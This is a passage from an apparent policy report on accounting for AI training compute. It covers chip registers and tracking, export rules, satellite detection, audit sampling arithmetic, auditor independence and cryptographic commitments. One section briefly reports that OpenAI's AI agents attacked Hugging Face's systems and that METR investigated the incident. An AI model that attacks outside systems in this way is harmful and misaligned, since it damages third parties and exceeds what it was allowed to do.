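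The cloud provider in B might rent its 15,000 chips to a reseller, which rents them to the developer. If the provider and the reseller both report this capacity, the chips are counted twice, as 30,000. If only the provider reports it, the provider's register lists the reseller as the customer and omits the developer.

A developer may also sign contracts through several subsidiaries with different names. US export controls have had the same problem. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025), the restrictions on certain lists of foreign companies used to cover only the companies named there. In September 2025 the Department of Commerce extended them to any company at least 50% owned by listed companies, but in November it suspended the change for a year. An ownership test finds subsidiaries that a name search would miss, although a 50% threshold would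 not cover a company that is 49% owned by listed companies.

Common identifiers would let authorities resolve most of these errors by matching entries:

- **Chips.** If the landlord and the cloud provider list the same 15,000 serial numbers, the authority counts those chips once. If each transfer record also gives the serial numbers and the dates of departure and arrival, chips on the road between A and B stay in the accounts.
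- **Sites.** A permanent code for each building, linked to its address and electricity meters, shows that the landlord's "Building 4" and the tenant's "East Campus" are the same place.
- **Legal entities.** Financial regulators already use the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code whose public register can also list a company's direct and ultimate parents. With these codes in every rental contract, an authority could follow the chips in B from the provider through the reseller to the developer and its parent company.

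Authorities would also need to agree on who reports what. For instance, the company that operates the chips could report the capacity, while landlords and resellers report only their contracts for it.

Chip serial numbers are better for counting capacity than for recording use, because a cloud provider may move a customer's work from one machine to another. A company can also falsify serial numbers or fail to disclose its parent company, so somebody has to check a few entries against the actual machines. Baker and colleagues do not consider a register of individual chips strictly necessary, but they expect it to make verification easier. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, seven of which include a register of chip locations.

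### Following chips from the factory

Identifiers don't help find chips that aren't in any register, so the authority also has to look for those. Sales records are a good place to start, because subtracting the number of chips at declared sites from the number sold gives the number still to find.

Koopmanschap and Barten think authorities could track nearly all new chips, since only a few companies can make them. TSMC dominates production and final packaging, and just three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that the chips need. If authorities tracked every new chip from the factory to its data centre, they would have to search only for chips sold before tracking began.

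Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for, or 20 times the hypothetical developer's fleet.

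Inspectors who know who owns a chip may still not know where it is. Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Alternatively, chips could report their own location by answering signals from servers around the world. An answer cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. Delaying the answer can make a chip seem farther away, but a chip can seem nearer only if someone extracts the secret key it uses to sign its answers and uses that key in another device closer to the server. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting this key the main security problem.

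Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can help locate the company's chips. A program on the customer's servers collects data from the chips and sends it to a service that Nvidia runs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require specialised AI cloud providers outside the United States to use the software. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the system covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia has disclosed no penalties for providers that refuse. The chips covered are about 0.5% of the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's count.

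A seller's count can go out of date quickly. US and Singaporean authorities have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, over suspected diversion of Nvidia chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said his company had "counted every one" of the chips there. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* also reports that Megaspeed's landlord in Malaysia ended its contract in April and gave 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another customer. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, that capacity could power about 49,000 chips. Any chips Megaspeed had in the building would have had to move or change hands, so an earlier count would no longer show where they were or who controlled them.

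### The Chip Security Act

In the United States, the Chip Security Act would make some form of tracking compulsory for exported chips, but it was not yet law in early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. His was the last approval needed from congressional leaders, according to unnamed sources in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet voted on this one or published the final text.

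The Chip Security Act would direct the Department of Commerce to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The version that the House committee approved would accept periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site and give the Department up to a year to impose the requirement. In a blog post, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, objects that companies can move chips before an inspection they expect. He proposes making inspections random or announcing them at very short notice.

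People also disagree about whether tracking by signal would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment on his account.

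An inventory might be the more useful of the two methods for compute accounting because it gives the number of chips at a site. Neither method measures what the chips are doing. The Act would also leave out chips that stay in the United States, so if the hypothetical jurisdiction A were the United States, its 20,000 chips would be exempt.

### Identifying the customers of cloud providers

A chip can be where its owner declared it and still be training a model for a customer no authority knows about. Identifying that customer requires the cloud provider's records, and the provider must have checked who its customers are and who owns them.

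The US interim rule of 16 November 2026 makes such checks more important. The Department of Commerce had previously advised that its export rules did not cover renting out computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the customer (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Now a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives companies from China and other restricted countries access to large amounts of computing power. This includes access through an intermediary and by companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those countries (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The rule therefore addresses resale and subsidiaries, two of the problems with separate registers.

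The licence requirement begins at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak rate multiplied by the number of bits in its number format. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this threshold equals about 750 H100s. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would perform about 9 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, just under the EU's threshold. A limit of this size would therefore also suit compute accounting.

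The limit still applies to chips split among several buildings if the buildings are digitally linked. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data as examples of such links. But if a customer rents 700 H100s from each of five unconnected providers, each provider sees an amount below the limit.

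Suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre has customers from the restricted countries. A refusal to answer is a warning sign that the supplier has to resolve, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Most of the records stay with the companies, but the rule requires monthly reports from US companies that receive chips without a licence in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil.

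The rule is about export control, so a provider can comply without reporting a large customer from an unrestricted country. If the hypothetical developer left C out of its declaration, the provider there might have the developer's name and ownership on file without any AI regulator knowing.

### Permits, satellite images and electricity

Large data centres are hard to hide because they need building permits, grid connections and cooling equipment. Epoch AI used public sources and earlier research to find candidate sites, then confirmed details with permits, company documents and satellite images. The sites in its catalogue hold 15% of the 20.2 million chips. This low coverage seriously limits the catalogue's use in checking that declarations are complete, although Epoch AI looked only for large sites and a wider search would find more.

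Smaller sites more closely resemble ordinary buildings. The table shows sizes, cooling equipment and data-centre counts from Koopmanschap and Barten, and adds the time each site would need to reach the EU threshold at 40% utilisation.

| H100s or equivalent | Power | Cooling equipment | Known data centres with at least this much power | Time to perform 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335–1,325 | 29 days |
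| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers, also common on hospitals and hotels | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 | 10 months |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | 10,000–30,000 | 8 years |

A site with 10,000 H100s can be recognised by its cooling equipment. The chips fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. They caution that the 10-megawatt limit comes from a single study and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

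Satellites are more useful for California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP than for the EU's of 10^25. Reaching California's threshold in ten months takes about 10,000 H100s, which is roughly where detection becomes reliable, while reaching the EU's in the same time takes only 1,000. A developer could also reach 10,000 chips by linking two sites of 5,000, each below 10 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart expect advances in this kind of distributed training to let many data centres act as one, which is one reason they prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings.

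Computing power is harder still to detect when someone deliberately hides it. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think anyone can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they consider the upper end difficult to conceal. A utility would notice a constant load of 10 megawatts, but some factories and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads, and the United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines.

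Comparing different records can help inspectors find undeclared chips. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. If a site imported 1,000 chips but uses enough electricity for 5,000, an inspector should visit it. Baker and colleagues point out that building an undeclared site requires construction workers, maintenance staff, suppliers and accountants, any of whom might report it.

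### What nuclear accounting can and cannot teach

Countries have kept accounts of uranium and plutonium for decades. Under safeguards agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), each state runs a national accounting system and reports its stocks and every change in them. The agency compares these reports with the operators' records and sends inspectors to measure the material. When one state reports a shipment to another, the IAEA checks that the other state has reported receiving it and investigates differences. Authorities could match chip transfers in the same way, and the 5,000 chips in transit from A to B would be listed as unresolved until B reported their arrival.

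For each part of a facility, the accounts yield a figure called material unaccounted for:

opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock as measured.

The result is seldom exactly zero, because measurements have errors and some material sticks to pipes and equipment. The IAEA therefore assesses whether normal errors can explain the difference. It also uses absolute amounts called significant quantities. For plutonium, a significant quantity is 8 kilograms, roughly what someone might need for a bomb. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its measurements are accurate to 1%, the error can reach 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Large nuclear plants have the same problem as the fleet of a million chips, so the IAEA supplements their accounts with seals, cameras and more frequent measurements.

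The IAEA had good accounts of Iraq's declared nuclear material and checked it regularly, but its inspectors discovered Iraq's secret enrichment programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. In 1997 the agency's board approved a model for additional agreements that give inspectors more information and wider access.

Counting chips involves almost no measurement error because they are separate objects with serial numbers. In this respect they are easier to account for than plutonium, which a nuclear plant has to measure by weighing and analysing powders and liquids.

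In other ways, chips are harder to account for than nuclear material. Inspectors may later find missing plutonium, but they cannot recover a chip-hour once it has passed, so even a perfect count of the chips at the end of a quarter cannot show what they did during it. A customer can also use chips in another country without moving anything across a border. With no shipment to match, an authority would have to compare the provider's record of the service with the customer's record of its use. Nor does any international body oversee chips as the IAEA oversees nuclear material, with states obliged to report to it and admit its inspectors.

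The amount of compute that matters is also less stable than the amount of nuclear material that matters. The IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms reflects the physics of nuclear weapons, while Koopmanschap and Barten emphasise that better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. If the relevant amount fell from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP, 100 H100s could do that much computation in about ten months, and they and their cooling equipment would fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

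## Audits of declarations: sampling and the auditor's independence

The hypothetical developer's 50,000 chips could run thousands of jobs in a quarter, and each job leaves log entries and adds to a bill. An authority cannot examine all of these records, so it needs a reporting audit, in which an independent auditor checks the declaration against a sample of them.

In AI policy, "audit" usually means something broader than a check of reported figures. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) uses the term for outside verification of leading developers' safety and security claims, combined with an assessment of their systems and practices against relevant standards. Such an audit may include a safety evaluation, which tests what a model does, for instance whether it will help a user break into a computer. It may also review whether the company has adequate rules for managing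 risk and follows them. A reporting audit checks only the declaration, so a developer that declares 72 million chip-hours passes if the bills and logs match, even if its model is dangerous.

A reporting audit could still be part of a broader one, because Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see how a company allocates its compute. They also propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and at the highest they can rule out significant deception. Brundage and colleagues describe the lowest level as the best that current practice achieves and consider the top two not yet feasible. Even a careful audit of compute would belong near the bottom of this scale if it used only the developer's own logs.

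### From the declaration to the records and back

To test a declaration's accuracy, an auditor picks an entry, such as 15,000 chips in jurisdiction B for 60 days, and looks for the contract, the bill and the logs behind it. To test its completeness, the auditor picks a bill from the source records and looks for it in the declaration.

Suppose the developer leaves jurisdiction C out of its declaration. An auditor who traces the declared entries to the bills from A and B would find no fault, but C accounts for 21.6 million of the 72 million chip-hours on the three providers' bills, or 30%. If the auditor instead picks ten billed chip-hours at random and looks for each in the declaration, the chance that at least one comes from C, and is therefore missing, is 1 − 0.7^10, or 97%.

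This works only if C's bills are in the pile, so the auditor cannot rely on the developer to supply the list of providers.

### How many records to examine

If a share f of the records is false, a record drawn at random is sound with probability 1 − f, and n such records are all sound with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^n.

With 1% of the records false, a sample of 300 gives a 95% chance. The number needed for that chance is roughly 3 divided by f:

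| Share of records that are false | Records needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The sample size an auditor needs hardly depends on the total number of records, as long as that total is much larger than the sample. If the same share of entries is false, an auditor needs a sample of about the same size for a developer with a million log entries as for one with 50,000.

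The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every false record in the sample. If the evidence is so weak that the auditor recognises only half of them, the effective share of false records falls from 1% to 0.5%. Checking the same 300 records then gives a 78% chance of finding at least one false record, and the auditor needs to check about 600 to get back to 95%. Better evidence for each record, such as a measured utilisation figure from the cloud provider, can therefore improve detection as much as doubling the sample.

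The auditor must select records at random, and the developer must hand over the complete list of records before it learns which ones the auditor will examine. Otherwise the developer could correct only those records and leave errors in the rest.

Several authorities can share the work of auditing. Suppose A, B and C hold equal numbers of records and 1% of the total is false. If all the false records are in C, they make up 3% of the records there, so a random sample of 100 records from C has a 95% chance of including at least one. The table compares three ways to divide a sample of 300.

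| Records examined in A, B and C | False records spread evenly | All false records in C |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 100 and 100 | 95% | 95% |
| 145, 145 and 10 | 95% | 26% |
| 300, 0 and 0 | 95% | 0% |

Dividing the audit work among several authorities does little harm unless their effort is uneven, in which case it can do a lot. Authorities with different budgets will tend to produce the uneven effort in the second row, which looks as good as the first row if false records are spread evenly. But a developer that knows which authority examines the fewest records has a reason to keep its false records with that authority.

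### Sampling in proportion to chip-hours

A single job record may cover anything from a ten-minute test on one chip to a month of training on thousands of chips. Suppose the developer has 10,000 job records for the quarter, and ten of them are false and belong to an undeclared run of 10^25 FLOP. A random sample of 300 records has a 26% chance of including at least one of those ten.

But the ten records account for 6.4% of the fleet's quarterly capacity, so sampling chip-hours instead of records makes them easier to find. The auditor lines up the records, including those for idle time, gives each a length equal to its chip-hours, picks random points along the line and examines the record at each point. A job with a thousand times as many chip-hours is a thousand times as likely to come up on each draw. With this method, 46 draws give a 95% chance of finding the undeclared run. Financial auditors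 use the same method with dollars in place of chip-hours.

For a fleet of a million such chips, the same run would be 0.32% of capacity, and the auditor would need about 930 draws. The work grows with the fleet, but 930 records a quarter is still manageable.

Inspectors could instead begin with the jobs that use the most compute, as AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests for detecting prohibited AI research. This finds every large job, but a developer could hide a run by dividing it into many small jobs. Sampling chip-hours at random avoids this problem, because dividing a run doesn't change its share of the total chip-hours. An auditor can combine the methods by examining every job above a certain size and sampling the rest.

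Sampling by chip-hours also gives an estimate of how much compute is wrongly recorded. If six of 300 draws turn up false records, the best estimate is that 2% of chip-hours are falsely recorded, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 4.3%. For the invented fleet at 40% utilisation, 2% is 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP and 4.3% is 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

Six false entries may all be honest mistakes. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post about verifying treaties, warns that an agreement will collapse if the checking side treats every technical bug as a deliberate violation. It proposes that both sides agree beforehand on a series of steps, each disclosing more than the last, that ends in a finding of either error or bad faith. Testing the system before anyone relies on it would show which mistakes are common. An audit of a compute declaration needs the same preparation, especially if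 a single discrepancy might lead to a fine.

### Verified compute allocation disclosures

The most detailed plan for auditing a company's compute is Lifland's *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (November 2026). It proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute among AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports, ideally with government support. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which wants companies to slow the development of more capable AI. A company that promised to limit its research compute could use these disclosures to prove it had done so.

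According to Lifland, the auditor has to confirm that the compute it can see follows the claimed allocation and that there are no hidden uses outside its view. These are tests of accuracy and completeness, respectively. Lifland has medium confidence in the argument as a whole.

A week later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) set out how a company could produce the figures. The company would first log everything that runs on its chips, with the chip-hours, the chip type and the time. The table shows what else each entry would contain.

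| Type of work | Who is responsible | Further details in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner of the job | Code and datasets; links to other jobs it started |
| Serving customers | Customer's access key or login | Model, tokens, transcript, whether the exchange feeds into training |
| Internal use of models | Access key | Model, tokens, transcript, links to AI research jobs it started |
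| Monitoring for misuse | Owner of the job | Model, tokens, transcript, link to the work it monitors |

Some customers use a model on the condition that the company keeps none of their data, so the log would contain no transcripts of their exchanges. An auditor could confirm how many tokens the model processed for such a customer but could not see what the work was.

In the second step, the company converts all chip-hours to a common unit, classifies each job by whether it makes AI more capable, and estimates idle compute. In Dean and Larsen's example of a finished disclosure, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research, 4% to other research, and 4% to checking for misuse, while 7% is idle. Most of the rest serves customers, but exchanges the company later uses for training add another 2% to the capabilities share.

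In the third step, the company would publish the percentages, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, its chip conversion rates, any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve and an estimate of the error. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it had classified as not improving capabilities, drawn in proportion to their compute. In the fourth step, an outside auditor would verify the disclosure.

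Those 30 projects are a sample of the kind described above. If a tenth of the compute in that category really went to capabilities research, the sample would have a 96% chance of including such a project. If a hundredth did, the chance would be 26% for one report but over 99.9% for a year of 26 reports. Someone reading the project's description would still have to recognise it as capabilities research. The sample also leaves out jobs logged as serving customers or as idle time, so the auditor would have to test those separately.

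Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their figures through a channel that carries penalties for false statements. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires and move as soon as possible to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation. They expect chief executives and boards to check the figures more thoroughly if false ones could have legal consequences. They acknowledge that executives could still lie and that staff could mislead them.

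These disclosures break down a company's compute and do not give totals for single models. The underlying logs could help establish a model's total training compute, but the entries for research jobs list code and datasets without naming a model. An auditor would have to work out which jobs contributed to the total.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a post about agreements between states, expresses doubt that it is enough to verify aggregates such as a model's total compute or the split between training and inference. An auditor with access to the individual log entries can also examine the jobs behind each percentage.

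### The 6% claim and the classification of research

Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method would not be reliable enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to get around it. They claim that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. This figure is a forecast rather than a measurement from an actual audit, and it depends on those measures working as intended. In a version they posted on the AI Futures Project's blog a day later, they write that they are not very confident in any given detail of the proposal.

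Whether 6% is good enough depends on the purpose. If it means six percentage points of a company's compute, the true figure behind a reported capabilities share of 66% could be anywhere from 60% to 72%, so most compute would still go to capabilities. But Larsen and Dean also discuss a cap of 15%, and a company that reported exactly 15% could be using 21%. The margin is too wide for compute thresholds. Six per cent of the invented fleet's quarterly capacity is 6.5 million chip-hours, enough for 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold. In a fleet of a million chips, it would be enough for 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP.

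The classification of research may be the hardest part of a declaration to audit. Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. They admit that they cannot give a crisp definition and that many edge cases exist. For example, training a model to follow instructions more exactly makes it less likely to do something its user did not want, but also more useful. They do not think the exact boundary matters much, provided that no company can make large gains in capability with compute from outside the capabilities category.

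That condition is hard to check, because an auditor who reads a job's code a week after it ran may not know what the company will learn from the result. Two competent auditors could disagree about the same job even if both read the records correctly. A reporting audit can establish whether 10,000 chips ran a given program on a given day, but whether the program counts as safety research is a judgement. An auditor would do better to report such cases separately than to include them in an error rate.

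Small classification mistakes also have a large effect on the smaller category. Dean and Larsen would use a mixture of AI and human reviewers to classify jobs. Suppose the reviewers wrongly place 5% of the capabilities research in the example under other research. This moves 3.2% of the company's compute and raises the share for other research from 4% to 7.2%. The company could then appear to use almost twice as much compute for safety as it does.

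### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The sampling arithmetic assumes that auditors report the false records they find. In most industries, the company under audit selects and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports too much may lose the client.

The best evidence on this arrangement comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, India. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been required to hire an audit firm each year to measure their emissions and report the results to the regulator. Under the existing safeguards, the regulator certified audit teams every two years, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false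 report.

Plants, auditors and the regulator nevertheless agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the measurements at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to have such an audit. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system in 2009 and 2010, while the others continued to hire their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

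- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not replace it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within about two weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeat measurements earned more, up to 52,500 rupees against 35,000 for the least accurate.

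The colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants under the old system, which showed how much their auditors had been hiding. Across all pollutants, 29% of these auditors' readings falsely put a plant within the legal limit. The results for dust in the air were especially clear:

| Share of dust readings just below the limit (75–100% of it) | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants under the new system |
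|---|---|---|
| Auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat measurements | 19% | 14% |

The new system made false reports of compliance about 80% less likely. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution where they were assigned and paid centrally, so better auditors joining the new system cannot explain the difference. Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

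Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three parts together, so they cannot measure each one's effect separately. They argue that the parts depend on each other. A higher fee without repeat measurements leaves room for bribes, and repeat measurements achieve little if auditors still need a reputation for leniency to be rehired. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began in the second year, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers did not assign it at random.

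The new system did not make reporting more complete. In both years, about 70% of the plants under it submitted a report, and the rate among the other plants was not significantly different. More frequent inspections did not substitute for honest audits. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a companion report by Duflo and colleagues, gives preliminary results for plants where government inspections doubled from two to four a year. Inspectors cited these plants for more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that remain between an inspection and a penalty.

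### Transferring the Gujarat system to compute

Compute audits should be easier to re-check than pollution audits, because a second auditor can examine the same log entries and bills as the first. A college that re-checked a plant's pollution ten days after the auditor's visit was measuring different smoke. If the first auditor examined 300 records and wrongly approved 5% of them, re-checking 60 of the 300 at random would have about a 97% chance of exposing at least one mistake. But if the developer had falsified the logs from the start, both auditors would accept them, so the second auditor should also obtain some records directly from the cloud provider.

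Auditors who are paid centrally need a fee that covers their work. A flat rate suited plants of roughly similar size, but AI developers differ much more in size. The fee could instead depend on the sample size, which would be, for instance, 46 draws for the hypothetical developer and 930 for one with a million chips.

Random assignment is the hardest part of the experiment to transfer to AI audits. The experiment could draw on 42 audit firms in its first year, but few organisations know how to audit an AI developer, and some of those may have worked for the company being audited or for a competitor. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors in either direction, but the field is so small that this could exclude many qualified people. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report on California's law by Ziosi and colleagues, lists one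 contributor who has since joined Anthropic, another who has joined OpenAI and a third who now works at the California office that receives the companies' filings.

Duflo and colleagues also cite evidence on payment from outside India. In one study, two credit rating agencies rated the same companies, but one was paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake. In 2002, the United States did not adopt compulsory rotation of financial auditors, although three former heads of the securities regulator supported it, but it placed auditors of public companies under an independent oversight board. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with power to withdraw accreditation. They also urge research into payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies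 they examine.

### Audit duties in laws and bills

None of the American measures considered here combines all the parts of the Gujarat system. They also deal mainly with safety and risk management, so they would need added provisions to cover compute declarations.

Tech Times cites the International Association of Privacy Professionals as saying that independent third-party audits are the core concept of Illinois' SB 315. Requiring an outside auditor prevents the developer from examining itself. Gujarat's old system also required outside auditors, but it failed because plants could choose and pay them.

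California's SB 813 concentrates on who may act as a verifier. The version the legislature passed in August 2026 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to certify independent verification organisations by 1 January 2028 (Stan, 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*). Certification can exclude incompetent verifiers, but Gujarat's regulator had certified every auditor in the experiment, including those who reported false readings. Certification would be more useful if the agency also arranged for a random sample of the verifiers' work to be repeated, because the results would give it evidence for withdrawing a certificate.

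It is too early to tell who would appoint or pay the auditor under the FRONTIER Act, because Representative Lori Trahan had released only an outline of its new audit duties by the end of November. A separate discussion draft by Trahan and Jay Obernolte, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to undergo an audit every six months. Tech Times reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, would license the auditors and receive their results directly, and that the auditors could have no ties to the companies they monitor.

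The effect of that ban depends on whether an audit fee counts as a tie. If it does, someone other than the developer must pay the auditor, as in Gujarat. Otherwise, a developer could still choose among licensed auditors and reward the most lenient. The draft would also fine developers up to $1 million a day for misleading an auditor. The fine would help an honest auditor obtain true records, but it would not make a reluctant auditor examine them.

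The voluntary White House accord follows the old Gujarat model most closely, because the companies hire the auditor themselves. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each also aims to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by the end of January. If that committee, rather than management, selected the auditor, management might have less influence, though the company would still pay.

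### METR and the OpenAI credits

The question of payment has already come up. METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, investigated how OpenAI's AI agents came to attack the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Stan reports that the inquiry used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided for free. METR worked with a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. Stan contrasts this with the 60 independent experts whom Europe appointed in June.

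METR had practical reasons to accept the credits. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, and a small team could hardly have read them all without AI. The credits also went into the investigation, and METR could not keep them as income. But a group that relies on such gifts may worry about receiving the next one, and OpenAI could limit an inquiry by limiting the credits. The company's own model might also overlook the same things in the messages that the agents did. A public fund could pay for the computation, and auditors could repeat a random part of the analysis with another company's model to check for anything OpenAI's model missed.

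*Frontier AI Auditing* calls for alternatives to having companies pay their own auditors. Three METR employees are among its co-authors, but the paper states that authorship does not imply endorsement by an author's employer.

Anthropic defended its arrangement with METR in November, after inviting the group to study how fast its AI development was accelerating. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, wrote that METR had received sensitive internal data and had "complete independence to form their own conclusions", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His statement addresses the concern that a company might dictate the findings, although Anthropic had chosen METR itself.

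In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators such as METR in AI companies, with access like an employee's to systems and training processes. Evaluators auditing a company's reports would then be much more likely to notice an unlisted cluster or a mislabelled job. But Duflo and colleagues cite research suggesting that it is psychologically impossible for auditors to remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Rotating the embedded staff and having outsiders re-check their work would reduce the risk of bias.

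McCandlish also acknowledged that Anthropic had redacted a lot of METR's report, which made the work harder for others to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help competitors speed up development. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted version while giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. A regulator with the full report could then have the redacted parts rechecked without making them public.

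## Comparing records that cannot be shared

Redacting a report keeps its secrets from the public, but somebody still has to read the full version, and for some compute records no single reader may be acceptable to everyone. To add up the invented run in A, B and C, someone would have to know how much computing three competing cloud providers rented to the same customer. Providers treat such figures as trade secrets, and competition law may stop them from exchanging the figures directly. A developer's logs can contain its customers' conversations, which privacy law protects, and a government may classify the size and location of data centres that do military work. Any of these can block a comparison even if the law allows an authority to check the declaration.

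Cryptography lets record holders compare some facts about their records without showing them to each other.

### Fixing a record before an inspection

A cryptographic commitment fixes a record so that its holder cannot change it before a later inspection. It usually uses a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, while changing one digit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

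Suppose the provider in B enters 21.6 million chip-hours in its records and sends the authority the hash of that entry. A year later, it shows the entry to an inspector, who hashes it again. If the two hashes match, the entry has not changed. The provider must add a long random number to the entry before hashing it. Otherwise the authority could hash every plausible number of chip-hours and see which one matched.

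The holder of a large set of records can hash each record, then hash the results in pairs, and repeat until a single hash remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last hash commits the holder to every record in it. To open one record out of a million, the holder shows that record and 20 hashes, and the remaining records stay hidden. An auditor can therefore sample a log without receiving all of it, and the holder cannot alter the selected entries after learning which ones they are.

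A developer can also commit to its reported utilisation and the stated purpose of each job before it sees the provider's bills. It then can't change those reports to explain away a gap, as firms in Ecuador did with their reported costs.

### Finding a customer on two lists

Private set intersection finds the names that appear on two lists and hides the others. The providers in A and C could use it to find out whether they have a customer in common. Exchanging hashes of their customers' names would not be safe, because so few companies train large models that each provider could hash all of those companies' names and look for matches in the other's list.

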